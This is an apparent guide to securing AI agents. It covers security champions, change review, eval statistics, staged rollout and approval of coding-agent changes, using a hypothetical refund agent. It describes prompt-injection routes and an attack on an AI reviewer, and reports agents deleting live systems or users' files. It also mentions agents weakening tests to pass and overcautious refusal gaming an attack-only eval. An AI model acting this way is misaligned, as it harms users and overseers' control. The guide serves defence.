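Training can start small. In OWASP's guide for champions, one practitioner recalls that champions at their company started by just drawing diagrams of how data moved through their teams' systems and labelling the sensitive parts. A diagram of the refund agent would take an afternoon and show customers' addresses going to the model's supplier, which may surprise people. Black Duck (2026) reports that short lessons given when people need them are replacing multi-day courses, and finds a 29 per cent increase in firms offering security advice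 through open collaboration channels.

The champion's main regular task is a first-pass review. At AWS, a Guardian checks that the design documents, threat model and automated test results are complete and good enough before the central team's final launch review. The refund team's champion would compare the intake form with the agent's real settings. If the form lists read access to orders but the credential also allows edits, the champion can have the mismatch corrected the same day. But the champion shouldn't approve the agent, because they belong to the team that wants to launch it.

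Champions need a named specialist for questions they can't answer, and an agreed time for a reply, perhaps one working day. They also learn from one another, though regular meetings don't guarantee it. Opdenbusch (2025), in *Enabling Security Champions*, describes a company where champions met every two weeks but mostly listened to speakers and asked few questions. After collecting feedback, the company moved them into small groups that worked on their own projects, and brought everyone together only every four weeks. The change sounds sensible, but Opdenbusch's slides include no measurements of whether it made the software safer.

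Recognition matters because a product manager may not notice work that prevents a problem. AWS sends senior leaders a quarterly newsletter listing the number and impact of the reviews their Guardians completed, and awards coloured belts for sustained contributions. Forrester thinks many champions care more about making a meaningful contribution than about merchandise. It suggests testing rewards with champions before setting a budget.

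Champions leave or change teams. If the refund team's champion is the only person who knows why the daily cap is $5,000, a successor may raise it to stop customers complaining. A page of notes on past decisions and a deputy who does every third review would make the handover easier.

### Do champions make software safer?

The best-known figures come from AWS. With Guardians, it had 22.5 per cent fewer medium and high severity findings in security reviews and took 26.9 per cent less time to review a new service or feature. A finding is a weakness that the central security engineers discover during the review. *What “security is our top priority” means to AWS* (Yue, 2022) gives the underlying numbers: about 2,000 trained engineers, 15,973 fewer findings and a saving of 210,216 days. The days saved must be mostly waiting time added up over many reviews, since they total more than 570 years.

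AWS doesn't explain how it calculated these results. It says the time saving applies when a Guardian was involved, so it probably compared reviews with and without one. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the numbers are large. If 15,973 findings are 22.5 per cent of the number AWS would have expected without the programme, that number is about 71,000.

The greater problem is that Guardians are volunteers. A team in which somebody volunteers for extra security work may already have been more careful, and would then have had fewer findings even without a Guardian. AWS's approach makes this more likely. AWS started with people its engineers already knew were interested in security, and it suggests piloting with teams that already prioritize security, among others.

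Fewer findings could mean that the Guardian fixed the weaknesses before the review, as the programme intends, or that the reviewers trusted the Guardian's submission and looked less closely, which would also save time. Neither figure is a count of breaches. A company with 100 volunteers could get better evidence by randomly choosing 50 to start as champions now and having the other 50 start six months later. Before the second group starts, reviewers who don't know which teams have champions would examine the products of all the teams.

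In the fifteenth edition of Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, 67 of 121 firms, or 55 per cent, had formed a group of security champions (activity SM2.3). These are people from across the organisation with above-average interest or skill in security, which they bring to development, testing and operations teams. A firm can have such a group without having a champion in every team. Only 41 firms trained their champions, which BSIMM counts as a separate activity, so at least 26 of the 67 had champions but did not train them.

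The scorecard for Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) shows that 55 of 111 organisations had champions. The group of firms changes with every edition, so the drop needn't mean that firms are abandoning the idea. Of the 23 firms that joined for BSIMM14, 57 per cent had no champions at the time. Firms that stay tend to acquire them. Among the 49 BSIMM14 firms with at least two assessments, the number with champions rose from 13 at the first to 37 at the second, nearly three years later on average, which was the largest increase for any activity.

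Synopsys, which owned Black Duck at the time, wrote that BSIMM14 firms with champions scored 25 per cent higher than firms without them, and that the decision to run a programme has a measurable impact on the score. But older security programmes have higher scores and are also more likely to have champions, and Black Duck writes in the report that it doesn't have enough data to tell cause from effect. The difference in how common champions are among high and low scorers is also uncertain, because Black Duck puts the share of firms with champions at more than 80 per cent in the highest-scoring group and 20 per cent in the lowest, but at 88 and 38 per cent a page later. The score counts security activities, including having champions, so a high score shows that a firm does many things about security but not that criminals break into its software less often.

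Academic studies are smaller but more useful for understanding what goes wrong. *Security Champions Without Support* (Gutfleisch, Schöps et al., 2023) followed the appointment of champions in five development teams at a large e-commerce company, using OWASP SAMM to measure the teams' security practices and conducting 15 interviews. Adoption of secure practices varied widely between the teams. The champions differed in knowledge and commitment but agreed that the company's security experts and management gave them too little support. Every team had a champion, so the study can't show how the teams would have done without one, but it suggests that appointing a champion achieves little by itself.

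*Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion* (Jaatun and Cruzes, 2021), a Norwegian case study for the research institute SINTEF, examines agile teams, which build software in short cycles and often neglect security because nobody prioritizes it or sees its relevance. It treats security as an innovation that somebody has to push through. Cruzes adds in a conference talk, *Do you even Champion?*, that a champion's success also depends on how leaders work with them. *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues, 2023), a study at the software company Visma, surveyed 73 champions and interviewed 11 people. Volunteers and assigned champions differed notably in motivation and in how they described their tasks, and the company had trouble with onboarding, communication and training.

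*Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams* (Aalvik, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, 2023) is a systematic literature review that found 11 primary studies and compiled from them 14 steps and 32 actions for establishing a programme. That is nearly three recommended actions per study, so a company should probably treat the list as a set of ideas to try.

None of these studies covers teams that build agents, so the case for champions on those teams relies on an analogy with ordinary software. The analogy holds only to the extent that the champion understands how agents differ.

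### What an agent team's champion needs to know

Practitioners have begun to update champions' training. In a talk in November, Harris (2026) proposed teaching champions to write secure instructions for AI tools, spot design flaws peculiar to AI, add points where a human checks an automated process, and look for fake third-party packages in code. Harris runs a company that builds champion programmes and so has a commercial interest in the proposal. The talk is mainly about developers who write code with agents. The refund team may do that too, but its champion also has to know about the agent the team ships.

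A good course in secure coding is still worth taking, since the harness is ordinary software. Beyond that, the champion should first learn about tool permissions, and ask of every tool who chooses its inputs. The shop's order lookup takes an order number, and support staff have used it safely for years because they type the number themselves. When the agent uses it, the number may come from an email, so a stranger can ask about somebody else's order. The dependable fix is to make the tool return only the orders of the customer whose case the agent is handling, whatever number the model supplies. The champion should also check tools in combination. Changing a delivery address and sending a replacement for a broken vase are both reasonable tasks, but an agent that can do both can send the shop's goods to a thief's address.

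Experience with older attacks can mislead a champion about untrusted inputs. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, and a champion who expects one may relax once the team installs a filter. Listing everything the model reads and who can write it is more useful. The refund agent reads emails and delivery notes, and perhaps also product descriptions from outside sellers or words in a photograph of the damage. These inputs are the starting points for the board's threat model.

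The champion must also be able to read the agent's logs. An ordinary payment log might record a $35 refund at 14:02, which is enough for accounting but doesn't show why the agent issued it. To find out, the champion needs the email, the versions of the model and system prompt, every tool request with its values, and what each tool returned. The model may also have written an explanation, but that explanation can be wrong. A good exercise is to pick ten refunds a week and reconstruct each one from the log. If the champion can't do this under normal conditions, the team is unlikely to manage it during an incident. Because these logs contain many customers' names and addresses, the team should limit who can open them.

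The champion should pay as much attention to which cases an eval includes as to how many. An agent that refuses every refund would get a perfect score on an eval made up entirely of attacks, so the set needs plenty of genuine claims, including badly written ones from angry customers. The champion should ask the support workers for examples, since they know what those claims look like.

### How the role goes wrong

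The most common complaint is probably that champions have responsibility without authority. Hocke and Cano, whose *Security Champions* draws on experience of being a champion and of building a programme, point out that a champion has no formal authority over teammates or the team's priorities, and that the security staff don't manage the champions either. They suggest building influence in other ways, such as through expertise, useful information and being a colleague others want to imitate. This may well persuade a fellow developer to fix a credential, but it will help less when the product manager wants to launch on Friday and the daily cap isn't ready. The champion should then be able to hold the release until a specialist has looked at it, for at most one working day, so that a mistaken worry causes little delay.

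Champions also burn out. Forrester blames vague responsibilities that keep growing until the champion can't fit them in with their main job. A developer who agreed to check intake forms may, a few months later, be answering everyone's questions about AI. Forrester recommends a narrow scope, an agreed amount of time, a review of the workload once or twice a year, and a graceful way out for people who have lost interest. Hocke and Cano also warn that a group of champions will lose energy at times, and advise organisers to watch for it. Recording champions' hours would help, because a manager could then see when someone is spending nine hours a week on a four-hour role.

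A more successful champion may create a different problem, because colleagues come to rely on the champion and stop thinking about security themselves. For this reason, SAFECode wants champions to become coaches. When a developer adds a tool to the refund agent, that developer should fill in the new line of the intake form while the champion asks questions. The team can test itself when the champion goes on holiday. If nobody else can say which account the agent uses or how to switch it off, the champion has been doing too much.

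According to Forrester, only 7 per cent of organisations use dedicated tools to measure whether their security champions programme reduces real risk or changes behaviour. Many count champions and meeting attendance, but both can rise while champions are giving up on the role, so few companies would notice the problem from their figures.

### Will AI reviewers replace champions?

A champion with four hours a week can't read everything that a team now produces with coding agents. Black Duck argues that manual review can't keep pace and that companies should move to continuous automated checks. It sells such products, but its point about manual review is hard to dispute. An AI reviewer can read every change within minutes, at any hour, and compare the intake form with the agent's actual permissions each time. For that part of the first-pass review, it will often be better than a tired developer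 with a checklist.

The shop's AI reviewer also creates work. If it raises 60 possible problems a week and someone needs five minutes to judge each, that takes five hours, which is more than the champion's whole time allowance. Someone must also tell the reviewer what matters at this shop, for instance that the reference field reaches customers' bank statements. Black Duck reports a 10 per cent rise in the use of custom rules that make automated code review catch problems specific to AI-written code, and a champion who knows the product is well placed to write them.

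Some companies combine security champions with security review by language models. A conference recap on daily.dev (2026) describes one such approach, presented by Mudita Khurana of Airbnb, in which the champions programme is tied to the company's career ladder. The recap reports no comparison between champions and language models, so how much of a champion's work the models can take over remains a matter of judgement. They will probably take over some of the reading and checking first. Persuading a manager to delay a launch and getting a worried colleague to speak up are harder to hand over.

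The AI reviewer also needs oversight. It reads text that others wrote, including comments in code from outside the company, and an attacker can try to use that text to make it pass a bad change. If it can approve or block changes by itself, it is another agent with access to the shop's systems and should have its own entry in the register and a named owner.

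## Reviewing changes to an agent

Agent change review is a pre-release check of any change that could affect what an agent does or can access. An AI reviewer that reads only the team's code will miss changes made elsewhere, such as a new model from the supplier.

### What counts as a change

The table lists the main kinds of change to the refund agent. The agent's memory is whatever the harness keeps from earlier steps or conversations. Retrieved documents are texts, such as the returns policy, that the harness looks up and adds to the model's input. Reasoning settings control how long the model works on a problem before it acts.

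| Change | What can go wrong | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model interprets the same instructions differently | Both versions' results on the same test emails, with security cases scored separately |
| System prompt | A line meant to shorten replies also leads the agent to skip the order check | The full text that reaches the model, and results with and without the new line |
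| Tool or its description | The lookup tool gains the ability to edit orders, or a reworded description leads the model to pick the wrong tool | A list of everything the tool can now do, and logs of the tools the agent chose in tests |
| Permission | The same mistake costs more | A new estimate of the most the agent could lose in a day, and a test of the limit in the payment system |
| Memory | The agent forgets a customer's earlier message, or carries an attacker's instruction into later cases | Tests with long and interrupted conversations, and with two customers in succession |
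| Retrieved documents | The agent follows an outdated policy, or a page that an outsider has edited | A list of who can edit the documents, and results on emails that depend on them |
| Reasoning settings | The agent answers faster but overlooks a condition in the policy | Results on the hardest emails, alongside speed and cost |
| Harness code | A retry pays a refund twice | Ordinary code review and tests, plus replays of past failures |
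| Silent supplier update | The agent behaves differently although nobody at the shop has changed anything | Results from a fixed eval that runs every night |

Even the model version can be hard to identify, because a supplier may use one name for several models. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August 2026, its coding agent Codex kept using the July versions under the same names, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The shop should ask its supplier for a dated identifier. If there isn't one, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises recording when each eval ran and treating later results as possibly affected by a model change.

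A new model can also make an old permission more dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers without a sandbox to confine it to a safe area (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to create a temporary home folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home folder, and deleted the real one by mistake. Reviewers of a new model should therefore reread the agent's permissions, even if they haven't changed.

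Reviewers need to see a system prompt as the model receives it, since the harness may assemble it from several places. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began to echo users' hate speech. xAI blamed an update to other code that had brought back a set of discarded instructions, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours. xAI used ablations (removing one part of a system and testing it again) to find the responsible lines. One of the lines it identified, quoted by Willison (2025), told Grok to reply "just like a human". A reviewer who only read that line would probably have approved it because it looks harmless.

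### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model itself.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's evals, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. Users could switch back, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most stayed with the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

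The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The harness was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The bug also made the harness resend text that it could have reused, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early.

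Several human and automated code reviews had missed the bug, as had unit tests of small pieces of code, end-to-end tests of the whole program, and employees who used the product. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. Some customers routinely returned to idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Simon Willison had 11 open when the postmortem appeared and estimates that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones (Willison, 2026). The shop's equivalent would be a customer who answers the refund agent's question two days later, which a tester in a hurry is unlikely to try.

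On 16 April Anthropic released its Opus 4.7 model, which tended to be wordy, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and limit most final responses to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing and the usual evals had shown no regression. During a later investigation, engineers ran ablations of the system prompt with a broader set of evals, and one showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Anthropic doesn't give the eval's number of tasks or margin of error, so the true size of the drop is uncertain.

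The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic had started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

Anthropic also tried its automated Code Review tool on the code that had introduced the bug. Given all the relevant repositories, the tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This was one bug, which the investigators already knew about. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the tool raised, or whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the extra repositories. Opus 4.7 was also released three weeks after the bug was introduced. But context is easy to provide, and the shop could let its AI reviewer read the code for the order database and payment system as well as the harness.

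Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, keep testing the effect of individual lines, and apply instructions written for one model only to that model. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the agent less capable, and said more employees would use the exact public version. That last measure alone might not have caught the bug, because the display change hid it even when Anthropic tested public versions.

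The postmortem came seven weeks after the first change, and many users were angry about the wait. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and that some users felt "gaslit". Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec, was glad that Anthropic was addressing the problems but called the delay "crummy". Anthropic replied that it had documented the causes in full, and executives had earlier pointed out that its public changelog listed the changes to latency and token use.

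Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes how users had meanwhile been comparing benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude Code had shifted from reading files first to editing them straight away. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that these symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later identified, though its postmortem doesn't confirm every claim.

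While Anthropic was still looking for the bug, it could have said so. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, argues that developers most need an acknowledgement during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause. OpenAI admitted a related mistake. It had not proactively announced its sycophantic GPT-4o update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. The shop should tell its support workers about every change to the refund agent before release, so that they know what to suspect if refunds start to look odd.

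### Faults below the product

Some faults lie in infrastructure that the product team never sees. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that ran its models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Neither Anthropic's evals nor its early releases to small groups caught the problem. The evals missed it partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evals and planning to run them continuously on the live systems.

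A thorough investigation can also find no single cause. When users complained about Codex in autumn 2025, OpenAI's engineers found several small causes, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off, so that fewer things could differ between users. They even found two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools, but concluded that these did not affect performance.

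The shop can't inspect its supplier's servers, but it can run the same 200 test emails every night through an unchanged copy of the refund agent that can't make real payments. If the score falls sharply, or the agent starts looking up orders twice, the cause is probably on the supplier's side.

### Preparing a change for release

Reviewers can compare two agents only if they know exactly what each consists of. Jarmak's list of what to hold fixed during a comparison includes the model version, its settings, the exact prompts, the tools and their permissions, the harness and the evaluator that scores the results. The team should give each combination of these, along with the retrieved documents and memory format, its own version number and write that number in every log entry.

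Version numbers help only if every change to the live agent creates a new version. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025 because somebody had edited its system prompt and bypassed xAI's review process. The shop's live agent should load its system prompt only from an approved release, so that an employee who skips the review cannot put an edit into effect.

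Whoever proposes a change writes down its expected effect before seeing any results. They might write, "Replies will be a fifth shorter. Refund decisions will stay the same." This makes it harder to pick out whichever numbers look good afterwards. It also shows the reviewer where to look for side effects, since the second prediction needs a test as much as the first. The team should release changes one at a time where possible. If it has to release a new model and a new system prompt together, it should also test each with the old version of the other.

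The team then runs the old and new versions on the same eval. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of test cases that covers the main tasks and past failures and runs automatically whenever the model, prompts or major documents change. Past failures are particularly useful but hard to reproduce, because the agent may act differently the next time. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that records the model's outputs and tool results from a failed run, then replays most of them while running the repaired code. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, its tests flagged every unrepaired version and accepted the repairs. Such a replay can check the harness, but a new model needs fresh runs because its outputs would be different.

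An average can hide a serious problem. If the refund agent gets better at simple claims and worse at claims for broken glass, its overall score may not change. *CASPER* (2026) therefore looks for regressions in groups of related cases, which vary less by chance than single cases and can show problems that the total hides. *AgentDevel* (2026) bases the release decision on individual cases that used to pass and now fail. The shop should rerun such cases several times before blocking a release, since some will have failed by chance.

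There is still little evidence that release checks like these work. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed one system through 38 evaluation runs. The check approved 36 and flagged two for rollback. It caught some errors that ordinary software tests had missed, such as descriptions of features that didn't exist. No approved version triggered a rollback in later runs, but the study had no comparison group.

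### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the refund agent handles 80 per cent of test emails correctly, and a new system prompt would reduce this to 77 per cent. At 2,000 emails a day, that means 60 more mistakes every day. The shop wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a fall, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. It also accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If each version runs on its own random sample of emails, the number needed for each version is approximately

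n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. Here it is 0.16 + 0.177 = 0.337, so n = 7.84 × 0.337 ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,900 independent trials per version. The difference is squared in the last term, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many trials.

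Running both versions on the same emails can reduce this number considerably, because a paired comparison removes the variation that comes from some emails being easy for both versions and others hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the gain in precision "free" and recommends paired comparisons wherever feasible. For results that are either right or wrong, the part in square brackets becomes d − (p₁ − p₂)², where d is the share of emails on which the versions disagree. If they disagree on 10 per cent, the shop needs about 860 emails, each run once on both versions, for a total of about 1,700 runs, compared with nearly 5,900 without pairing.

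Pairing saves less when the two versions disagree on more emails. Two versions whose successes were unrelated would disagree on about 34 per cent of the emails, and pairing would then save nothing. An agent's randomness adds to the disagreement. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times and found that the score from a single run of a 500-task benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. Substantial variation remained even at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to remove chance from the model's choice of words.

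Running each case several times reduces this noise, but repeats can't replace new cases. In one of Miller's examples, an eval with 198 questions can reliably detect differences as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. Further repeats would help less and less, because the 198 questions are only a sample of what people might ask. The shop also learns much less from 20 rewordings of one customer's email than from 20 different emails. Miller found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the margin of error.

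Without pairing, a small team with 200 test emails would have only about an 11 per cent chance of detecting the fall from 80 to 77 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detection, the fall would need to be about 12 points, or about 6 with pairing if the versions disagree on 10 per cent of the cases. When the eval shows no significant difference, the reviewer should therefore write "no sign of a large fall" rather than "no regression".

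Pairing can still make a small eval much more useful. Suppose the old version gets 160 of the 200 emails right and the new one gets 150. If the results are treated as two separate samples, this difference could easily be due to chance. But suppose 14 emails were passed only by the old version and four only by the new one. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass/fail results, uses only those 18 emails. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 per cent of the time, so the reviewer has good reason to stop the release.

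Free tools such as *evalci* (2026) can do these calculations, and the shop can probably afford a few thousand runs. Writing thousands of realistic emails and deciding the right answer to each would take much more work. A small team might do better to write test cases for the most expensive mistakes, read every new failure, and use limits such as the daily cap to contain small regressions it can't detect.

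### Why security needs its own score

Suppose an eval has 1,000 emails, of which 20 contain prompt injections. The old model gets 784 of the ordinary emails right and resists 19 of the attacks, for a total of 80.3 per cent. A new model gets 824 of the ordinary emails right but resists only 10 attacks, for a total of 83.4 per cent. A reviewer who saw only the totals would approve the new model, even though it fails to resist half of the attacks.

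The two kinds of performance can diverge because a model that follows instructions more diligently may also follow an attacker's, and a more persistent one may take steps nobody asked for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, though the absolute rates were low. Its GPT-5.2-Codex was less resistant than the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. OpenAI considered this acceptable because it didn't expect anyone to use the model for conversation. That reasoning would not apply to a shop that used the model to answer customers' emails.

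The shop should therefore set a separate minimum score for security cases, so that gains in quality can't offset security failures. Each attack should run many times, because a single run can easily miss a rare fault. Reviewers should look at what the agent tried to do as well as the outcome. If the agent requests a forbidden $500 refund and the payment system refuses, the customer receives nothing, but the model has still become easier to manipulate.

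A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated as attackers invent new ones, so large changes also call for a red-team exercise. Some changes need a security review even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. If a developer replaces the refund agent's credential with one that can also edit prices, every test email will give the same result as before, and only comparing the permissions will reveal the change.

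### Staged release and rollback

Evals can't cover everything customers will write, so a new version should be introduced to real emails gradually. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes shadow deployment, in which the new version processes live traffic but its outputs go only to a log. The shop's harness would let the new version look up orders and would record its refund requests without carrying them out. Staff could then read the cases where the old and new versions disagreed.

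The next stage is a canary release, in which the new version handles a small share of real cases. Suppose the refund agent's new version gets 5 per cent of the emails, with its own account and a cap of $250 a day. This limits the damage but makes small problems slow to detect. If the new version's share is 100 emails a day, detecting the fall from 80 to 77 per cent would take about 16 days, even when comparing against all the old version's emails. An even split would take about three days but expose half the customers to the new version. Both calculations assume that somebody checks whether each decision was right. A canary release is therefore best at catching large or obvious failures.

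The team should decide in advance what would trigger a rollback. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests signs such as leaked data and unusual patterns of tool calls. For the refund agent, these might be a jump in refunds per hundred emails or any refund without an order lookup. The old and new versions need to run on the same days, because comparing this week's refunds with last week's can mislead in January, when people return Christmas presents. Even then, a comparison on live traffic is harder to interpret when that traffic is shifting, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns.

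Waiting also gives slower problems time to appear. Claude Code's bug appeared only after an hour of idleness, and a customer wrongly turned down by the refund agent may take a week to complain. The shop could wait a day after a minor edit and two weeks after a change of model, but an urgent security fix should go out faster, with someone watching it.

A rollback has to restore the whole previous version, including the model, system prompt and harness. The old system prompt may work badly with the new model, and the old harness may not be able to read notes that the new version saved in memory. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a recovery procedure that the team tests, with snapshots of memory where necessary. The shop should practise the rollback on a quiet day and measure how long it takes. It should also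 check that the supplier still offers the old model and that the old version doesn't have a security hole that the new one fixed. If no earlier version is safe, the shop should switch the agent off and have staff answer the emails.

Whoever is on duty should be able to start a rollback without asking the reviewers first. A rollback will stop further mistakes, but it can't recover refunds the agent has already paid. The shop can use the version number in each log entry to find the affected customers.

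## Approving changes made by agents

The developers of the refund agent use a coding agent, which writes much of the harness, edits the settings of the shop's servers and can run commands on the order database. A mistake by the refund agent costs up to $200, but one wrong command from the coding agent could delete every order the shop has taken. The shop therefore has to decide which of the coding agent's changes need approval, and how to make sure that reviewers actually look at the changes they approve.

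### The Amazon outages

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system. Drawing on accounts from four people familiar with the matter, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had made the change without the second person's approval normally required. The company had reportedly set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

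Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. The incident affected one service, a tool for tracking AWS costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

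Amazon nevertheless made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that the company hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage by hand. But most engineers would hesitate to delete a live system to repair it, and a second approval is meant to catch the cases where someone doesn't. If the newspaper's account is correct, the agent chose to delete the system and had permissions broad enough to do it, so neither user error nor AI error alone explains what happened.

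The dispute resumed in March 2026, after four severe incidents hit Amazon's shopping site within a week. In *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), Ars Technica carried a Financial Times report on a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' characteristics. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

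Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers working with AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved such a tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims.

Other reports suggest the two accounts may be closer than they sound. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers working on 335 critical systems had to document their changes and get two reviews. If that is accurate, Amazon did add approvals, but for everyone who changed those systems rather than only for engineers who used AI. Outsiders can't confirm which account is right because the documents are internal.

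### An identity of its own

If Kiro had used an account with fewer permissions than the engineer's, the misconfigured role might not have mattered. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a set of recommended controls for coding agents, advises giving an agent's tools a dedicated credential with less access than the developer's. The shop could then let the coding agent read the order database's structure but not its customers' addresses. The logs would also distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's, and the shop could disable the agent without locking the developer out.

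Separate accounts for agents can create a loophole, however. Many teams configure their code-hosting service so that nobody can approve their own change. If a developer asks a coding agent for a change and the agent submits it from its own account, this rule doesn't stop the developer from approving work that nobody else has looked at. Teams should therefore treat whoever set the task as an author of the change and require approval from somebody else.

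The coding agent doesn't need a production credential. It can submit its change to a deployment program, which waits for approval and then applies exactly the version the reviewer saw. If anyone, including the agent, edits the change afterwards, the approval lapses. In an emergency, an engineer may need to act before a reviewer is free. The shop could issue a credential that lasts an hour, alert a second engineer when someone uses it, and review the commands the next morning.

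### Rules and judgement

Software can check much of a change before a person sees it. AWS distinguishes deterministic checks, which give the same result every time, from non-deterministic ones, in which a language model makes a judgement. Deterministic checks suit anything the team can state as a rule. For example, the shop could automatically reject a change that contains a password, raises the refund agent's daily cap above $5,000 or gives any agent access to the payroll.

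Fixed rules can't check whether a change does what the developer wanted. AWS gives the example of an agent that is asked to fix a bug and also disables an unreliable test, in code that may still pass every scan. A model that compares the change with the original request has a good chance of catching the extra edit, but it may miss the same edit another day or flag a harmless one. AWS recommends both kinds of check and says neither is enough alone. It sells tools for both, but the distinction is useful whatever tools a team buys.

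Because of this difference, the shop can block a release when a change breaks a rule, but it sends problems that a model flags to a person. Standing instructions such as "never put credentials in code" are no more dependable here than in the refund agent's system prompt, so a scanner still has to check the code for credentials.

A coding agent shouldn't be able to change the rules used to judge its work. An agent told to make a failing test pass can do so by fixing the code or by weakening the test. A team can keep its policy files where the agent has no write access, and require a person to approve every edit to an existing test.

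### Fifty changes a day

Suppose a coding agent submits 50 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 16.7 hours a day, more than two reviewers could manage in eight-hour days even if they did nothing else. Reviewers also have their own work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which the median developer said they spent six to ten hours a week on review. At eight hours a week each, the team would need more than ten developers to keep up. Two reviewers with four hours a day each would have less than ten minutes per change.

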